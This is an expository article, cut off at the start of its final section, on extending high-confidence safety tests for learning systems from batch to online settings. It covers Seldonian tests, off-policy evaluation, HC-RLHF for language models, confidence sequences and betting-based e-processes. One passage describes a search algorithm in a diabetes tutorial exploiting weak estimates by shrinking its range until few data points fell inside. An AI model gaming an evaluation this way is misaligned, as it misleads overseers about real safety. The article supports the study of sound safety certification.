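# Extending high-confidence safety tests from batch to online learning with confidence sequences

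## The batch safety test and its fixed sample

A high-confidence safety test is a statistical check on a machine-learning system before its release. A learning algorithm proposes a candidate, which may be a model, a decision threshold or a policy (a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation). The user sets a limit on some expected harm, such as the share of cases that end badly, and a limit on the probability of releasing a candidate that exceeds the harm limit. The candidate counts as unsafe until the data show otherwise.

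The safety test is usually run in batch. Someone gathers a sample of fixed size, runs the test once and acts on the result. Many systems instead learn online, where cases arrive one at a time, the system keeps changing, and its operators want to release an improvement as soon as the evidence allows. The batch guarantee does not automatically extend to this setting. The main tool for extending it is the confidence sequence, a running bound that holds at every sample size at once.

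### The Seldonian framework

The standard setting for such tests comes from Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

$D$ is the data, $a$ is the algorithm and $a(D)$ is its output. The function $g$ measures undesirable behaviour, and a value above zero means a violation. With a harm limit of 5%, for instance, $g$ is the expected harm rate minus 0.05. The user supplies $g$ and the error level $\delta$, and the algorithm's designer must ensure that the inequality holds. Only $D$ is random, so the probability describes how often the algorithm would return an output that violates the limit across the datasets it might have received.

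A model trained only for accuracy can still be unfair, so a separate constraint may still be needed. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the same work, gives an example. Two groups of job applicants have aptitudes that average 1 and −1, and each applicant's résumé score equals aptitude plus noise. The line with the smallest squared error predicts that aptitude is two thirds of the résumé score. On average, it underrates the first group by a third of a point and overrates the second by the same amount. More data does not correct this, because the most accurate line is not the fair one.

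A typical Seldonian algorithm splits its data into two parts. It uses one part to choose a single candidate that should perform well and should also pass the coming test. It then runs the safety test on the other part. If the test succeeds, the algorithm returns the candidate; otherwise it returns "no solution found". By convention that answer satisfies the constraint, since nothing new goes out and the existing system stays in place. (Whether the existing system is itself safe is a separate matter, and the convention does not settle it.)

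### A test from Hoeffding's inequality

The simplest safety test needs only the assumption that harm scores lie in a known range. Take $n$ test cases, independent draws from the population, and let $Z_i$ be 1 if case $i$ ends in harm and 0 if it does not. Write $\mu$ for the candidate's true harm rate and $\bar Z$ for the observed rate. The danger is a lucky sample, in which $\bar Z$ falls well below $\mu$. For any $s>0$, Markov's inequality gives

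$$\Pr(\mu-\bar Z \ge t) \;\le\; e^{-snt}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\,s\sum_i(\mu-Z_i)}\Big].$$

Independence turns the expectation into a product of $n$ factors. Hoeffding's lemma bounds each factor by $e^{s^2/8}$, because each score lies in an interval of length 1. The right-hand side is then at most $e^{-snt+ns^2/8}$, which is smallest at $s=4t$, where it equals $e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the margin:

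$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The test releases the candidate if $\bar Z + t$ is at or below the limit. If the candidate is unsafe, meaning that $\mu$ exceeds the limit, it can pass only if $\bar Z + t$ falls below $\mu$, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. Passing an unsafe candidate is a false certification, the error the test is designed to keep rare.

For example, with a harm limit of 5%, $\delta = 0.05$ and 2,000 test cases, the margin is about 2.7 percentage points. A candidate with 40 harms has an observed rate of 2% and an upper bound of 4.7%, so it passes. With 50 harms, the observed rate is 2.5% and the bound is 5.2%, so the test returns "no solution found". A candidate can have at most 45 harms and still pass. With fewer than 600 test cases, no candidate can pass, even with no harms, because the margin alone exceeds the limit.

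This test is cautious. An exact binomial calculation, which uses the fact that each score is either 0 or 1, would let the same candidate pass with up to 83 harms. Hoeffding's margin must hold even for the highest-variance distribution on the interval, and the scores vary much less when harms are rare. Many Seldonian algorithms therefore use Student's t-test, which accounts for the observed spread but assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such reasonable but false assumptions "quasi-Seldonian".

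Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, measured the difference on skewed data by computing 95% lower bounds on a mean in 100,000 trials. A distribution-free bound made no errors, which means it wasted data. The t-test was too cautious with small samples and approached the allowed 5% error rate as samples grew. A bootstrap bound, which resamples the data to estimate the spread, stayed near 5% throughout. These were lower bounds on a reward. For an upper bound on harm with the same skew, I expect the t-test would not be cautious enough, because a small sample that happens to miss the rare severe cases understates both the average and the spread.

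### Why the candidate needs fresh data

The proof above assumes that the candidate is fixed before the test cases come in. If the algorithm had used those cases to pick the candidate, it would favour candidates that were lucky on them. The 2015 paper illustrates this with two policies. If an algorithm tests both on the same data and returns whichever passes, each test can err with probability $\delta$, and the error probability of the whole procedure can reach $2\delta$. A real search covers far more than two policies. The three researchers therefore reserved data for a single test of a single candidate, using one fifth of their data for the search and the rest for the test.

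*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) simulates the alternative with 100 synthetic candidates, each slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. A rule that released any candidate that passed at the 5% level made a harmful release in 97.5% of runs. Dividing the error level by 100 reduced this to 3.0%. Choosing one candidate on an independent split also keeps the test valid, and developers can search that split as freely as they like. The simulated candidates' scores were independent, which inflates the error rate more than testing neighbouring versions of one neural network would, because the chance errors in those versions' scores tend to be similar.

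### Testing a policy on another policy's data

The test cases so far come from running the candidate policy itself. For a policy that doses insulin or treats patients, collecting such cases means letting an untested policy act on people. Off-policy evaluation avoids this by estimating the candidate's performance from data collected by a different policy. It relies on the importance weight, the ratio of an action's probability under the candidate to its probability under the policy that collected the data.

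Suppose a clinic's current policy gives a high dose to 20% of patients and a standard dose to 80%, at random. Among 1,000 patients, 200 received the high dose and 20 of them came to harm; 800 received the standard dose and 16 came to harm. The overall harm rate is 3.6%. The candidate would give the high dose to 60% of patients. Each high-dose record then gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each standard-dose record a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The weighted estimate is

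$$\frac{20\times 3 + 16\times 0.5}{1000} = 6.8\% .$$

That is the expected rate when 60% of patients have a 10% risk and the others have a 2% risk. A candidate that looked acceptable in the raw records would exceed a 5% limit.

The weights widen Hoeffding's margin, which grows in proportion to the range of the scores, because a single weighted score can now be as large as 3. With 2,000 cases the margin would be about 8.2 points, more than the entire limit, and getting back to 2.7 points would take nine times as many cases. When a policy makes a chain of decisions for each person, the weights multiply, so ten decisions with a weight of 3 each give a combined weight of 59,049. To deal with this, the 2015 paper caps large weighted returns before averaging them, which is valid for a lower bound on reward because capping can only reduce the estimate.

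If the old policy never took some action that the candidate would take, the records contain no data on that action, and the estimate comes out too low. Thomas and colleagues note this for rewards, where an underestimate is cautious. If the method is applied to harms instead, an underestimate makes the candidate look safer than it is. Preventing this requires that the old policy gave every relevant action some chance, or that the designer assumes the worst about the missing actions.

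A search can also exploit weak estimates. In the Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment*, a tutorial with simulated patients, the algorithm could at first propose any sub-range of an insulin calculator's settings. It shrank the range until only a few recorded days fell inside. The developers eventually fixed the range's size at a third of the original area. A held-out test protects against releasing a candidate chosen this way, but the user may then repeatedly get "no solution found".

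Still, the approach can work with realistic amounts of data. In the 2019 diabetes simulations, over 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never made a treatment change that increased the prevalence of low blood sugar, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. A comparison algorithm without the constraint often proposed policies that did increase it, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar.

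### A language model as the candidate

Importance weights are unnecessary where the candidate can act without hurting anyone, for instance by answering stored prompts in a laboratory. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) built a batch test of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model towards responses that people prefer. The paper's method, HC-RLHF, uses two scoring models trained on human comparisons, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness. It searches for a language model with high reward whose average cost plus a deliberately inflated margin stays below a threshold. It then runs a t-test on the resulting candidate with $\delta = 0.1$, using a safety set of 4,000 held-out prompts.

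In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and resampled training sets of 1,000 prompts, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. This barely supports the promised 10% limit on the failure rate, because even if the trials were fully independent, zero failures in 30 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 9.5% (at 95% confidence). Every candidate was safe and passed its safety test, so the trials are good evidence for the pessimistic training step, but they do not show whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

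A further experiment used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 72,000 training prompts and five cost thresholds, ranging from 0 to −12, the strictest. Safe RLHF, an earlier method that constrains cost during training but runs no final test, produced models that exceeded the two strictest thresholds. HC-RLHF met all five, with one trial per threshold. Both methods optimise against the same cost model used to evaluate them, so an independent judge is a useful check. On 100 unseen prompts, gpt-4o-mini rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties.

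### What the guarantee covers

The parameter $\delta$ limits the probability that a run releases an unsafe candidate, but not the share of released candidates that are unsafe, which can be much larger. Suppose the algorithm runs 1,000 times with $\delta = 0.05$. In 900 runs the search proposes a candidate just over the safety limit, and 45 of these pass the test by chance. In the other 100 the candidate is safe, and half of them pass. An unsafe candidate is released in 4.5% of runs, which is within the 5% bound, but 45 of the 95 released candidates are unsafe. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) summarises the Seldonian guarantee as a deployed policy that satisfies its constraints with probability at least $1-\delta$. This is correct only if runs that end in "no solution found" count as satisfying the constraints.

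The same work objects that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a model that a third party has already trained. This seems half right to me. The proof does not depend on who trained the candidate, as long as the test data are fresh, so a buyer could run the safety test on a purchased model. However, the test cannot repair a model that fails.

As Thomas and colleagues state, the guarantee does not cover harms that the user never wrote into $g$. It also does not cover harms that the measurement misses. In the language-model study, "harm" means the average output of a learned cost model, and this average can stay below its threshold while a few responses are very harmful, if the rest score low enough. Similarly, a constraint on the average harm rate permits a high rate in a small group unless the user adds a constraint for that group.

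The guarantee also depends on future cases resembling the test cases. Chittepu and colleagues assume that prompts in deployment follow the same distribution as prompts in training, but they note that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection. If a candidate passed last spring with 40 harms in 2,000 cases, the guarantee applies to last spring's population.

### Looking more than once

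Everything above also assumes a single test at a sample size chosen beforehand. If an operator instead reruns the test as data arrive and releases the candidate the first time it passes, each rerun gives an unsafe candidate another chance to pass by luck. Later data cannot undo such an error because the operator has already released the candidate.

*Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) simulates this for a rare harm with a limit of 2% and a nominal error of 5%. The simulated harm rate is exactly 2%, which counts as a violation in this setup, though a slightly higher rate would behave almost identically. One exact binomial test at 20,000 cases certifies the candidate in 4.4% of runs. The same test, recomputed every 5 cases up to 20,000, certifies it in 33.2% of runs, and half of those false certifications come within the first 1,275 cases. The effect is smaller for worse candidates. At a true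 harm rate of 2.5%, repeated testing leads to false certification in 5.9% of runs.

Simulations of ordinary significance tests give similar figures. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, found false positives in 37.6% of simulated two-group studies when the data were tested 100 times at a nominal 5% level. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of about 35% when testing after every 10 respondents, from 100 up to 2,500.

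*Always Valid Inference* (2015) states that if a test stops the first time the p-value falls below a fixed level, its error rate approaches 100% as the maximum sample size grows. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes an analyst who tests this way as "predestined" to make the error. A fixed-sample margin is the same multiple of the standard error at every sample size, while the gap between the observed and the true rate, measured in standard errors, keeps fluctuating as data accumulate. By the law of the iterated logarithm, that gap eventually exceeds any constant.

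"Eventually" can be a long time. In the 5% example, Hoeffding's margin is 5.6 standard errors for a candidate right at the limit, and the sample size at which random fluctuations would reach that margin has about three million digits. The test is conservative enough to mask the problem in this case, but the proof no longer covers what the operator is doing. Most of that extra protection disappears with a less conservative test, or with a limit near one half, where the same margin is only 2.4 standard errors.

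An operator can divide $\delta$ evenly among the looks only if their number is known in advance. With ten looks at 0.5% each, the margin at 2,000 cases grows from 2.7 to 3.6 percentage points, so the candidate may show at most 27 harms instead of 45.

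## How a confidence sequence stays valid at every sample size

A system that keeps receiving cases has no natural point for a final check, and its operator may want to check the evidence after every case. A confidence sequence allows this by giving an interval for each sample size such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all of them contain the true value.

Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*, set this guarantee beside the ordinary one. A confidence interval $C_n$ satisfies

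$$\text{for each } n:\quad \Pr(\mu\in C_n)\ge 1-\delta ,$$

whereas a confidence sequence satisfies

$$\Pr(\text{for all } t\ge 1:\ \mu\in C_t)\ge 1-\delta .$$

Suppose the same data collection is repeated 1,000 times with $\delta = 0.05$. The ordinary guarantee allows about 50 repetitions to miss the true value at 500 cases, about 50 at 600 cases, not all of them the same ones, and so on, so the number that have missed at least once keeps growing. The second guarantee allows about 50 repetitions in total to ever miss, however long the data collection runs.

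Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) prove in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that the second guarantee is equivalent to coverage at any random time. Coverage therefore holds whether the operator stops because the result looks good, because the money ran out, or for no particular reason.

A safety test needs only the upper end of the interval, $U_t$. The candidate is released the first time $U_t$ is at or below the limit. If the true harm rate $\mu$ exceeds the limit, this can happen only if $U_t$ falls below $\mu$ at some sample size, which has probability at most $\delta$. This bound covers all looks at the data for one candidate combined.

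### Dividing δ over every sample size

The most direct construction gives each sample size its own share of $\delta$. Shares of $\delta/[t(t+1)]$ add up to exactly $\delta$, because $1/[t(t+1)] = 1/t - 1/(t+1)$ and all the intermediate terms cancel. Putting each share into Hoeffding's margin gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(t(t+1)/\delta\big)}{2t}} .$$

In the running example, with a 5% harm limit and $\delta=0.05$, the error probability allotted to the 2,000th look is less than one in 79 million. The margin at that look is 6.7 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for a single planned test. Since 6.7 points is more than the 5% limit, no candidate can pass at 2,000 cases. Even a candidate that never causes harm needs 3,908 cases to pass.

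Adding up the separate error probabilities at every sample size is much more cautious than necessary because it counts the same mistake many times. The observed harm rates at 2,000 and 2,001 cases are almost identical, so a sample that misleads at one size nearly always misleads at the next. A better construction has to consider the whole sequence of data together and bound the probability that the interval is ever wrong.

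### Ville's inequality

A filtration is the record of everything the analyst has observed so far, which gains one entry after each case. A quantity is predictable if the analyst sets it using only the record from before the current case. A supermartingale is a running quantity whose expected next value, given the record so far, is no larger than its present value. If the two are always equal, it is also a martingale. If each bet is predictable, a gambler's wealth is a martingale in a fair game and a supermartingale in a fair or unfavourable one, however the gambler sizes the bets.

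Jean Ville proved the central result in 1939. If $W_t$ is a supermartingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative, then

$$\Pr(\text{there is a } t \text{ with } W_t\ge 1/\delta)\le\delta .$$

With $\delta=0.05$, a gambler who starts a fair game with 1 unit and cannot borrow has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 units, even if the game never ends.

*SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare events, gives the short proof. Suppose the gambler quits on first reaching 20 units, or after $N$ rounds if that never happens. No quitting rule based on the rounds so far can raise expected wealth above the starting 1 unit. Let $p$ be the probability of reaching 20 units by round $N$. Those runs alone contribute at least $20p$ to the expected wealth, so $p$ is at most 1/20. This bound holds for every $N$, so it also holds if the game never ends.

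Hoeffding's proof for the batch test already contains such a process. Written case by case, it is

$$W_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t} e^{\,s(\mu-Z_i)-s^2/8},$$

where $Z_i$ is 1 for a harm and 0 otherwise, and Hoeffding's lemma says that each factor has expected value at most 1. The batch proof applied Markov's inequality to this product at one sample size. Applying Ville's inequality instead shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds at every $t$ at once:

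$$\mu-\bar Z_t<\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{s\,t}+\frac{s}{8} .$$

The analyst must choose $s$ beforehand. The best value for 2,000 cases, about 0.109, gives a margin of 2.7 points at that size, the same as the fixed-sample test. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) point out this match in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*. It means that the operator of a test planned for 2,000 cases could also have checked the results earlier or later without widening the margin at 2,000. At 1,000 cases the margin is 4.1 points, compared with 3.9 for a fixed-sample test planned for that size. The method does worse far from the planned size, because its margin never falls below 1.4 points, however much data arrives.

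### The stitched boundary

As a limit on the total number of harms, that bound grows linearly with the sample size, while random fluctuations grow more slowly. Howard and colleagues therefore join many lines into a curve. They split the sample sizes into epochs that double in length, give each epoch a share of $\delta$, and tune one line to each epoch. Ville's inequality covers every look at the data within an epoch, so they only need to divide $\delta$ among epochs, not among individual sample sizes. The epoch from 1,024 to 2,047 cases gets about 1.1% of $\delta$, an error probability of 0.00056. Under the crude division, the same sample sizes together get 0.000024.

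A smooth curve drawn over the lines gives the stitched boundary. The published one-sided margin, for data whose tails are no heavier than a standard normal distribution's, is

$$1.7\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2t)+0.72\ln(5.2/\delta)}{t}} .$$

The two-sided version has 10.4 in place of 5.2 because each side gets half of $\delta$. Scores between 0 and 1 satisfy the tail condition at half the scale, so the leading constant for harm rates is 0.85. At 2,000 cases, the one-sided margin is 4.4 percentage points, and a candidate can pass with at most 11 harms, compared with 45 under the single planned test. A candidate with no harms can pass after 1,570 cases.

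The $\ln\ln$ term grows very slowly, and the law of the iterated logarithm rules out a slower rate. But the best long-run rate does not guarantee the smallest margin at realistic sample sizes. A boundary that is tighter at some sample sizes must be looser at others, because the total error probability across all sample sizes is limited to $\delta$. *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (2020) likewise finds no universally best way to divide the error probability among epochs.

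Howard and colleagues recommend their stitched formula only when the user needs a simple closed form. For practical work they prefer mixtures, which average the process $W_t$ over many values of $s$ instead of fixing one. The average is still a supermartingale, so Ville's inequality still applies. A normal mixture tuned to 2,000 cases has a margin of about 3.1 points at that sample size. The tuning need not be precise. In their two-sided 95% example, the margin is 3.0 standard errors at the sample size the mixture is tuned for and 3.6 at a hundred times that size.

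### Betting against the limit

All these margins are as cautious about rare harms as the batch Hoeffding test, because they rest on the same lemma. For a candidate whose true harm rate is 5%, a process that exactly used up the guarantee would keep an expected value of 1. Hoeffding's process, tuned to 2,000 cases, loses some expected value with each case and is down to about 0.09 by the 2,000th.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas remove the cut by building the wealth of a fair game directly. To test the hypothesis that the harm rate is at least 5%, the analyst starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses a bet $\lambda$ before each case. After the case, the new wealth is the old wealth times

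$$1-\lambda(Z_i-0.05).$$

A harmless case multiplies the wealth by $1+0.05\lambda$, and a harm multiplies it by $1-0.95\lambda$. The bet $\lambda$ must lie between 0 and $1/0.95$, about 1.05, so that the wealth never goes negative. If the true harm rate is $\mu$, the expected multiplier is $1-\lambda(\mu-0.05)$, which is at most 1 whenever $\mu$ is 5% or more. The wealth is therefore a supermartingale for every unsafe candidate, and the analyst can release a candidate when its wealth reaches 20.

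Suppose the true harm rate is 2%, and the analyst bets $\lambda=0.632$ throughout. A harmless case raises the wealth by 3.16%, and a harm cuts it to 40% of its previous value, so one harm cancels the gains from about 29 harmless cases. The average change in the logarithm of the wealth is

$$0.98\ln(1.0316)+0.02\ln(0.3996)\approx 0.0121$$

per case. Reaching 20 requires a total of $\ln 20\approx 3.0$, so release takes roughly 250 cases on average. The fastest route is 97 harmless cases in a row, which happens in about 14% of runs.

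A bet of 0.632 makes wealth grow fastest when the true rate is 2%. With this bet, the wealth equals the likelihood ratio of a 2% rate to a 5% rate, up to rounding, so the test is a version of Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s. A candidate with a harm rate of exactly 5% would eventually pass in between 4.8% and 5% of runs with no limit on length, which is almost all of the permitted error.

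A fixed exact binomial test can release a candidate after only 59 harmless cases, because $0.95^{59}$ is just below 0.05. Betting the maximum, $\lambda = 1/0.95$, gives the same result, since 59 harmless cases bring the wealth just above 20. However, a single harm reduces the wealth to zero and also fails the fixed test, and a candidate with a 2% harm rate gets through 59 cases without a harm only 30% of the time. A more useful fixed test takes 234 cases, allows up to six harms, and passes this candidate 81% of the time. A betting test with a smaller $\lambda$ takes slightly more cases on average but, if the operator keeps going, eventually passes the candidate with probability 1.

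How quickly the test can show that a candidate is safe depends on the bet. If the true rate is 3%, a bet of 0.632 needs about 1,130 cases on average, while the best bet for that rate needs about 610. If the true rate is 4%, the candidate is still safe, but wealth shrinks over time with a bet of 0.632, so the test will probably never show it. The error guarantee holds for any predictable bet, so a poor bet can delay or prevent a finding of safety but can't invalidate the guarantee.

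One remedy is to split the starting wealth equally among ten bets and add up the results. Because each bet starts with a tenth of the wealth, the best one may have to multiply its stake by 200 instead of 20, which takes at most about 1.8 times as long. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas instead adjust the bet as data arrive, making it larger when the estimated variance is small and shrinking it as the sample grows. The bets can depend on earlier test cases because each bet is fixed before its own case arrives, but the candidate must stay the same throughout.

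The method also does not require independent cases. It requires only that, for an unsafe candidate, the expected harm in each new case, given everything observed before it, is at least the limit. This condition can fail if the harm rate drifts, because a candidate that is unsafe only in some months does not satisfy it.

### From many tests to one interval

The 5% game gives a yes-or-no answer. To get a confidence sequence, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas run a separate game on the same data for every possible harm rate $m$, replacing 0.05 with $m$ in the multiplier. At each sample size, the confidence set contains every $m$ whose game has wealth below $1/\delta$.

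Although this is an infinite number of tests, $\delta$ needs no further division, because the set misses the true rate only if the wealth in the game with $m=\mu$ reaches $1/\delta$. Ville's inequality bounds the probability of that event, whatever happens in the other games. With $\lambda=0.632$ in every game, 97 harmless cases rule out rates of 5% and above, and 200 rule out 2.4% and above. An operator who only wants to know whether to release the candidate can play the 5% game alone. The full set also shows how far below the limit the candidate is.

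If the true rate does not change, the operator may keep the lowest upper bound found so far, so a later run of bad luck does not widen the interval again. Howard and colleagues warn that the intersection of all past intervals can become empty, most likely because the rate has drifted. In that case, they recommend using the current interval.

Statisticians call the wealth in the 5% game an e-process for the hypothesis that the candidate is unsafe. An e-process is a nonnegative running measure of evidence whose expected value, at any stopping time, is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) uses the same form to test whether a model setting's risk exceeds a limit. The candidate is released when the wealth reaches 20, but the wealth is also informative before then. Values of 19 and 0.1 are both too low for release, but only 19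 suggests that a few dozen more cases might be enough.

Every nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1 is an e-process, but some e-processes are not supermartingales. This wider class is useful when a candidate must satisfy two constraints, say one on harm and one on unfairness. An unsafe candidate violates at least one of them, but the tester does not know which. The tester can play one game against each constraint and track the smaller of the two wealths. If the candidate is unsafe, at least one game is unfavourable, and the smaller wealth never exceeds the wealth in that game. Releasing the candidate only when both wealths have reached 20 therefore keeps the total error at 5% without dividing that 5% between the constraints. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes this construction in general terms, as a gambler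 who plays many games in parallel and counts only the worst result.

Betting is a very general technique. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that every test martingale for the mean of scores between 0 and 1 has the product form above, for some predictable choice of bets. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* makes the wider claim that every admissible method for anytime-valid testing is based on e-processes. A method is admissible if no other valid method improves on it everywhere. The stitched boundary is also valid, but it discards some evidence so that it can be written as a formula.

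### What the flexibility costs

For the running example, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | When the operator may look | Margin at 2,000 cases | Most harms that pass at 2,000 cases | Cases needed with no harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, single test | Once, at a planned size | 2.7 points | 45 | 600 |
| Exact binomial, single test | Once, at a planned size | varies | 83 | 59 |
| Straight line tuned to 2,000 | Always | 2.7 points | 45 | 754 |
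| Stitched boundary | Always | 4.4 points | 11 | 1,570 |
| Shares of $\delta/[t(t+1)]$ | Always | 6.7 points | none | 3,908 |
| Betting with $\lambda = 0.632$ | Always | varies | 62 | 97 |

The betting test allows more harms at 2,000 cases than the single Hoeffding test, even though it can also be checked at every other sample size. So comparing an online test with a batch test can mislead if the two use different amounts of information about the variance. The fair comparisons are between Hoeffding's 45 harms and the stitched boundary's 11, and between the exact test's 83 and the betting test's 62.

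A wider margin requires disproportionately more data, because margins shrink roughly with the square root of the sample size. If the observed harm rate stays at 2%, a single Hoeffding test can pass the candidate at about 1,660 cases, while the stitched boundary needs about 4,460 and the crude division about 12,100. Howard and colleagues report that a good mixture stays within twice the width of the usual normal-approximation interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size, which still means up to four times the data for the same precision.

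Staying valid at every sample size also lowers the chance of detecting an effect by a deadline. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) takes 100 normally distributed observations with a true mean of 0.3 and tests whether the mean is zero. A single planned test detects the difference 91% of the time. A sequential likelihood-ratio test detects it by observation 100 only 79% of the time, even though it is given the true mean in advance.

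An operator without a hard deadline can recover the power that a sequential test loses at a fixed sample size. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) compares a fixed test of 2,676 observations, designed for 95% power, with a sequential test that has 73% power at that point. If the sequential test continues, it always detects a real effect eventually, and it uses fewer observations on average. *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022) similarly finds that, to reach a given power, the researcher must be prepared to collect a larger sample than a fixed test needs, but the average sample is no larger and sometimes smaller.

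This tradeoff seems good for safety testing when candidates' harm rates differ widely, because very safe candidates pass early and doubtful ones use the extra cases. It is less favorable when most candidates are just below the limit, because nearly every test is then long. Even with the optimal bet, a candidate with a 4% harm rate needs about 2,660 cases on average to pass a 5% limit.

### Asymptotic confidence sequences

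The bounds so far require scores in a known range, or some similar limit on their tails. Some measures of harm, such as the cost of an accident, have no such limit. In observational studies, where the analyst must also model who received which treatment, exact intervals may not exist even for a fixed sample. For fixed samples, statisticians usually handle these cases with the central limit theorem, under which the average of a large sample is approximately normal. Waudby-Smith and colleagues developed the counterpart for continuous monitoring.

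Their basic interval is centred on the sample mean and has a margin on each side of

$$\frac{\hat\sigma_t}{t}\sqrt{(t+r)\,\ln\frac{t+r}{r\,\delta^2}} ,$$

where $\hat\sigma_t$ is the estimated standard deviation and the positive constant $r$, chosen in advance, sets the sample size at which the interval is tightest. For independent draws from one distribution, it needs only slightly more than a finite variance. With 40 harms in 2,000 cases, a one-sided version tuned to that size has a margin of about 0.9 points, far below the stitched 4.4.

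The guarantee is weaker, though. An asymptotic confidence sequence has the same centre as some exact confidence sequence, which need not be known, and the ratio of their widths tends to 1 as data accumulate. The definition does not limit how much data this takes, so the chance of a false certification at the early looks could be well above $\delta$.

This is a real danger when harms are rare. If the first case is harmless, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the interval has zero width and applying the formula literally would release the candidate after one case. Howard and colleagues simulated a similar method, which puts an estimated variance into a normal mixture, on events with a 1% probability. Its intervals were too narrow, and its error rate exceeded the nominal 5%. An exact alternative, the empirical Bernstein bound, also adapts to the observed variance but corrects for having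 estimated it. It controlled the error rate, and its intervals were only slightly wider in large samples. In the running example, with 40 harms in 2,000 cases, the closed-form version of that bound has a margin of about 2.1 percentage points, which is small enough for the candidate to pass.

Waiting before the first look helps in practice, and Waudby-Smith and colleagues give a version that starts at a chosen sample size. They reject defining the guarantee by the error rate after an ever-later start, because any exact confidence sequence would meet that definition, even one with only 50% coverage. Such a sequence makes almost all its errors early, so its error rate after a late enough start is close to zero. *Martingalized U-statistics-based sequential inference* (2026) notes that matching the width of an exact sequence from a fixed starting point does not by itself imply coverage at all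 later times. When harm is a yes-or-no outcome, exact methods are available and easy to compute, so there is little reason to accept the approximation.

### When a planned schedule is better

Clinical trials have long used a compromise called group-sequential testing. The investigators fix a small number of interim analyses and calculate a boundary for them jointly, so that the total error is $\delta$. As *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) explains, the calculation usually treats the test statistics at these analyses as jointly normal with a known correlation. Dividing $\delta$ evenly among the analyses ignores this correlation.

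For one-sided tests at the 5% level, a single look requires a result 1.64 standard errors from the limit. With ten equally spaced looks, Stuart Pocock's boundary requires about 2.27 standard errors at each look, compared with 2.58 if $\delta$ is split evenly among them. A normal mixture allows unlimited looks but requires about 2.76 even at the sample size it is tuned for, which corresponds to roughly 50% more data than Pocock's ten looks.

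Investigators can also choose the schedule to suit their priorities. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary saves most of the error for late looks, so it rarely stops early but loses little power at the end, while Pocock's stops early more often. *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026) computes the allocation that minimises the expected sample size. In one three-look example, the optimal plan allocates 0.0449 of the total 0.05 error to the first look.

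A group-sequential test is therefore the better choice when results arrive in a few scheduled batches and testing has a definite end, as when a review board evaluates a model every quarter for a year. The normal approximation must also be accurate at the first look. With 200 cases and a 5% limit, only ten harms are expected, so an exact binomial calculation would be safer. If outcomes arrive one at a time, waiting for the next scheduled look wastes time. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) cites a proof by Silva and Kulldorff that for every group-sequential test, some fully sequential test can stop sooner.

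Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, offer another option for a test with a planned final sample size. After each case, the analyst calculates the probability that the planned test will eventually reject, treating the remaining observations as missing and assuming that the hypothesis under test is true. If the hypothesis is "the harm rate is 5%", this probability starts at the planned test's error level and is a martingale, so Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever gets high. The analyst can stop early once the probability passes a suitable threshold, without scheduling interim checks in advance.

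All these plans depend on people following them. Ramdas and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant. If a group-sequential test narrowly fails at its last look and the operator then adds another 500 cases, the calculated error level no longer applies, whereas a confidence sequence remains valid when those cases are added.

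## Daedalus: a batch safety test run in a loop

A confidence sequence follows one candidate as evidence builds up, but an online learner keeps proposing new candidates, and each release changes the policy that collects the next data. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas et al., 2015) describes a batch test that reserves fresh data for one candidate, and also runs that test in a loop. The loop is called Daedalus, after Icarus's father, who urged him to be cautious.

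The paper works with rewards instead of harms. A trajectory is the full record of one episode, such as one person's visits to a website. Its return is the total reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The algorithm's user sets a floor, and a policy is unsafe if its expected return is below it. In the experiments, the floor is an estimate of the initial policy's performance.

### The loop

Daedalus keeps a list of policies that it has declared safe. At first the list holds only the initial policy. Each iteration has five steps:

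1. Pick the listed policy with the highest predicted return and run it for a batch of trajectories.
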